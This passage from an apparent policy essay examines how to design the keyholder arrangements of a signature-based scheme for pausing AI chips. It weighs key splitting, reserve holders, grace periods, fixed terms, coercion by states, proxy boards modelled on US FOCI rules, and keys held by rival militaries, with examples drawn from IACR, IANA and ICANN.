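Accidents can create the same vacancy. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, could not finish counting its election. The count needed all three parts of a decryption key, each held by a different trustee, and *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement that one trustee had "irretrievably lost" theirs. Appointing a new trustee could not recover the result. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results* reports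 that the trustee resigned and that the association would switch to a system needing any two of the three parts.

The association's 2-of-3 rule would be wrong for the AI scheme because two affiliated holders could outvote the third. It would be better for each holder to split its own key among several of its officers, as IANA does with its recovery key. Any five of the seven fragments can rebuild that key, so it survives the loss of two. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that staff start planning to split the key again once more than one fragment is lost. A holder that split its key this way could lose a fragment without stopping the chips, and the scheme would still need all three holders.

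Splitting the key does not help if the whole organization becomes ineligible. One remedy is to choose reserve holders in advance and store their public keys in the chips. The panel could then appoint a reserve with a signed order instead of a software update. Speed matters because even a well-organized key change can take years. ICANN created its current replacement for the root key in 2024 and first published the new public key in January 2025. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes a changeover that was still under way. Most computers that check DNSSEC signatures must see the new key for 30 days before they trust it.

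Reserves can also weaken a pause. Suppose each holder independently had a 30% chance of giving in to pressure. A state would then have a 30% chance of success against a single holder, but a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) if there were three reserves and it could get every holder who refused disqualified. These figures are illustrative, but the risk is a good reason to allow only one replacement during a pause and never to accept a refusal as grounds for disqualification.

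A grace period would instead let the chips run for a few weeks after a signature failed to arrive. This would give the panel time to fill a vacancy, but a chip receives no signature after either a vacancy or a refusal, so a four-week grace period would delay every pause by four weeks. The chips could require the panel's signature before allowing any extra time, so that a refusal still took effect at once. But the panel could then override a refusal by calling it a vacancy, so the chips should accept only one short extension a year. A limit for AI chips should have no exception like the one in IANA's policy, which normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead but lets managers waive this limit in a disaster.

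Fixed terms allow a holder to be replaced without anyone having to accuse it. The holder leaves on a known date, and its successor can be vetted months beforehand. States may also have less reason to spend years gaining influence over a body that will soon lose its key. The weakness is that a term may end during a pause, and governments would then fight over the successor. If a two-year pause began at a random point in a five-year term, the chance of this would be 40%. Naming the successor at the start of the term would remove most of the opportunity for such a fight, but governments would then know years in advance whom to influence.

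The best combination is probably staggered fixed terms for ordinary changes and one or two reserves for emergencies. Grace periods are the least attractive of the three options, because even a short one delays the pause the scheme is meant to provide.

### Coerced signatures and coerced refusals

A state might force a holder to sign during a pause, or to refuse when there is no danger. Under a 3-of-3 rule, forcing a refusal is easier, because a single refusal stops the chips. To keep them running, a state needs a signature each week from every holder that would otherwise refuse, unless it steals their keys.

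If a keyholder were coerced into refusing to sign, everyone would notice the missing signature within a week, but a coerced signature is mathematically identical to a willing one. If Buterin is right about the danger, a coerced signature could also do permanent harm, while the chips can restart after a coerced refusal. This favours designs that make signatures hard to extract, even if they make refusals easier to force. A shutdown could still do serious harm, since hospitals and power companies may depend on the machines that stop.

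Splitting a holder's key among officers in different countries would make it harder to extract a signature. With seven officers in seven countries and a threshold of five, a government that seized the one officer on its territory would still need help from four other governments. However, detaining three officers would be enough to block the holder's signature. The protection against extraction also depends on where the officers and equipment really are. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, and in 2020 it discussed with the US government how to keep access to them. In Kühne's article, Davies warns that adding sites elsewhere would cost more and give attackers more targets.

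A holder could also destroy its key rather than surrender it. A state would then have little reason to raid the holder's offices, unless it expected to copy the key before it was destroyed. But Petrie lists destroying every authorization key as an attack, because it would permanently disable the chips. Under a 3-of-3 rule, losing one holder's key would have the same effect unless the appointing body could install a new one.

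The other holders may provide the strongest deterrent. If one holder reported that a government was forcing it to sign, the others could refuse to sign until the government stopped, so the government would lose the computing power it had tried to keep. This threat is believable only if the others are willing to stop their own machines. The threat fails when both affiliated holders want to continue, which is the case the non-military clause is meant for.

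Device-independence already discourages a state from forcing a holder to refuse authorization, unless the state has a large stock of unlicensed chips. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement would prevent one captured holder from stopping the world's chips, but it would also remove a lone holder's power to pause them, which Buterin's clause protects.

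A treaty could add trade sanctions against any state that coerced a holder, or commit chip-making countries to stop supplying it. These penalties might deter a medium-sized country. They would probably not deter the United States or China if its leaders believed they were weeks from winning an AI race, since the prize would seem larger than any penalty. Against such a state, a charter can realistically only make coercion slow and public.

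### Insulating a body from its owner

The scheme could try to make a body's military ties harmless instead of excluding the body. The United States does this with foreign-owned companies that do classified defence work. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* applies when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide certain matters at the company.

One solution is a proxy agreement, which is described in *Mitigation Agreements* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of the Pentagon that supervises these companies. The foreign owner gives its voting rights to three American citizens who live in the United States, can obtain a security clearance, and have had "no prior involvement" with the company or its owner. These proxy holders run the company independently and need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the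 assets, pledge the shares, merge or reorganize, dissolve the company, or file for bankruptcy. The owner's staff may not make routine business visits, and the company needs a plan covering email and telephone calls with the owner. The company reports on its compliance every year, and the agreement expires after five years.

A similar arrangement could let a civilian space agency hold a key despite its links to a defence ministry. A proxy board of three outsiders would decide whether to sign, and the agency's managers could not overrule them. This would help if the exclusion left too few candidates with the necessary expertise. It would also restrict day-to-day contact, which the exclusion does not. An unexplained telephone call from an officer would be a breach even if there were no excluded tie for a panel to find.

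A key-holding scheme could not copy the arrangement unchanged. Antonia Tzinova of the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that the foreign parent nominates the proxy holders, though the government vets them. An army should not nominate the people meant to resist it. An army could also use the owner's veto over reorganization to stop the key holder from breaking away. And proxy holders are not neutral, since DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires them to act in the company's interests in a way consistent with US national security.

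The larger difference is who enforces the agreement. If a foreign owner interferes, the Pentagon can revoke the company's clearance and, with it, the classified contracts that make the company valuable. No authority has similar power over a major army. A proxy board would therefore protect a key holder from casual influence and from managers who wanted to please a defence ministry, but not from a government determined to get the key holder's signature.

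Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* describes a May 2026 US proposal to extend reviews of foreign influence to contractors without clearances and their subcontractors. A key-holding charter needs a comparable rule for the companies that supply signing equipment, because the sample criterion would not stop an honest holder from buying rigged machines from a company like Crypto AG.

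### Giving keys to rival militaries

A more radical alternative would drop the exclusion and give keys to armies that distrust each other, such as those of the United States and China. Holders would not have to prove that they had no military ties, because all of them would be openly military. They would also be hard to coerce, since the US government can fine a charity or arrest its directors but cannot do that to the People's Liberation Army.

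Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services might trust the United States to check China's compliance with an AI agreement, and China to check that of the United States, because each would want to catch the other cheating. If both had keys, neither could secretly authorize only its own machines. Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement, in which a state approves its own licences while its rival monitors the approvals. The rival could then detect a secret authorization but not block it.

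Giving keys to rival armies offers no protection when both agree to continue. Each may fear that the other has hidden chips, or believe that it is about to win, so both may sign every week while the danger grows. Buterin's clause is meant to prevent this. Rivalry could also cause needless pauses, since either army could threaten to stop the world's licensed computers during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

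The two approaches work better together. The American and Chinese armies could each hold a key, as Buterin's wording allows, and a non-military body could hold the third and refuse to sign if both armies wanted to continue. Both governments would then have a reason to pressure that body, so its officers and signing equipment should be outside both countries and, as far as possible, their allies.
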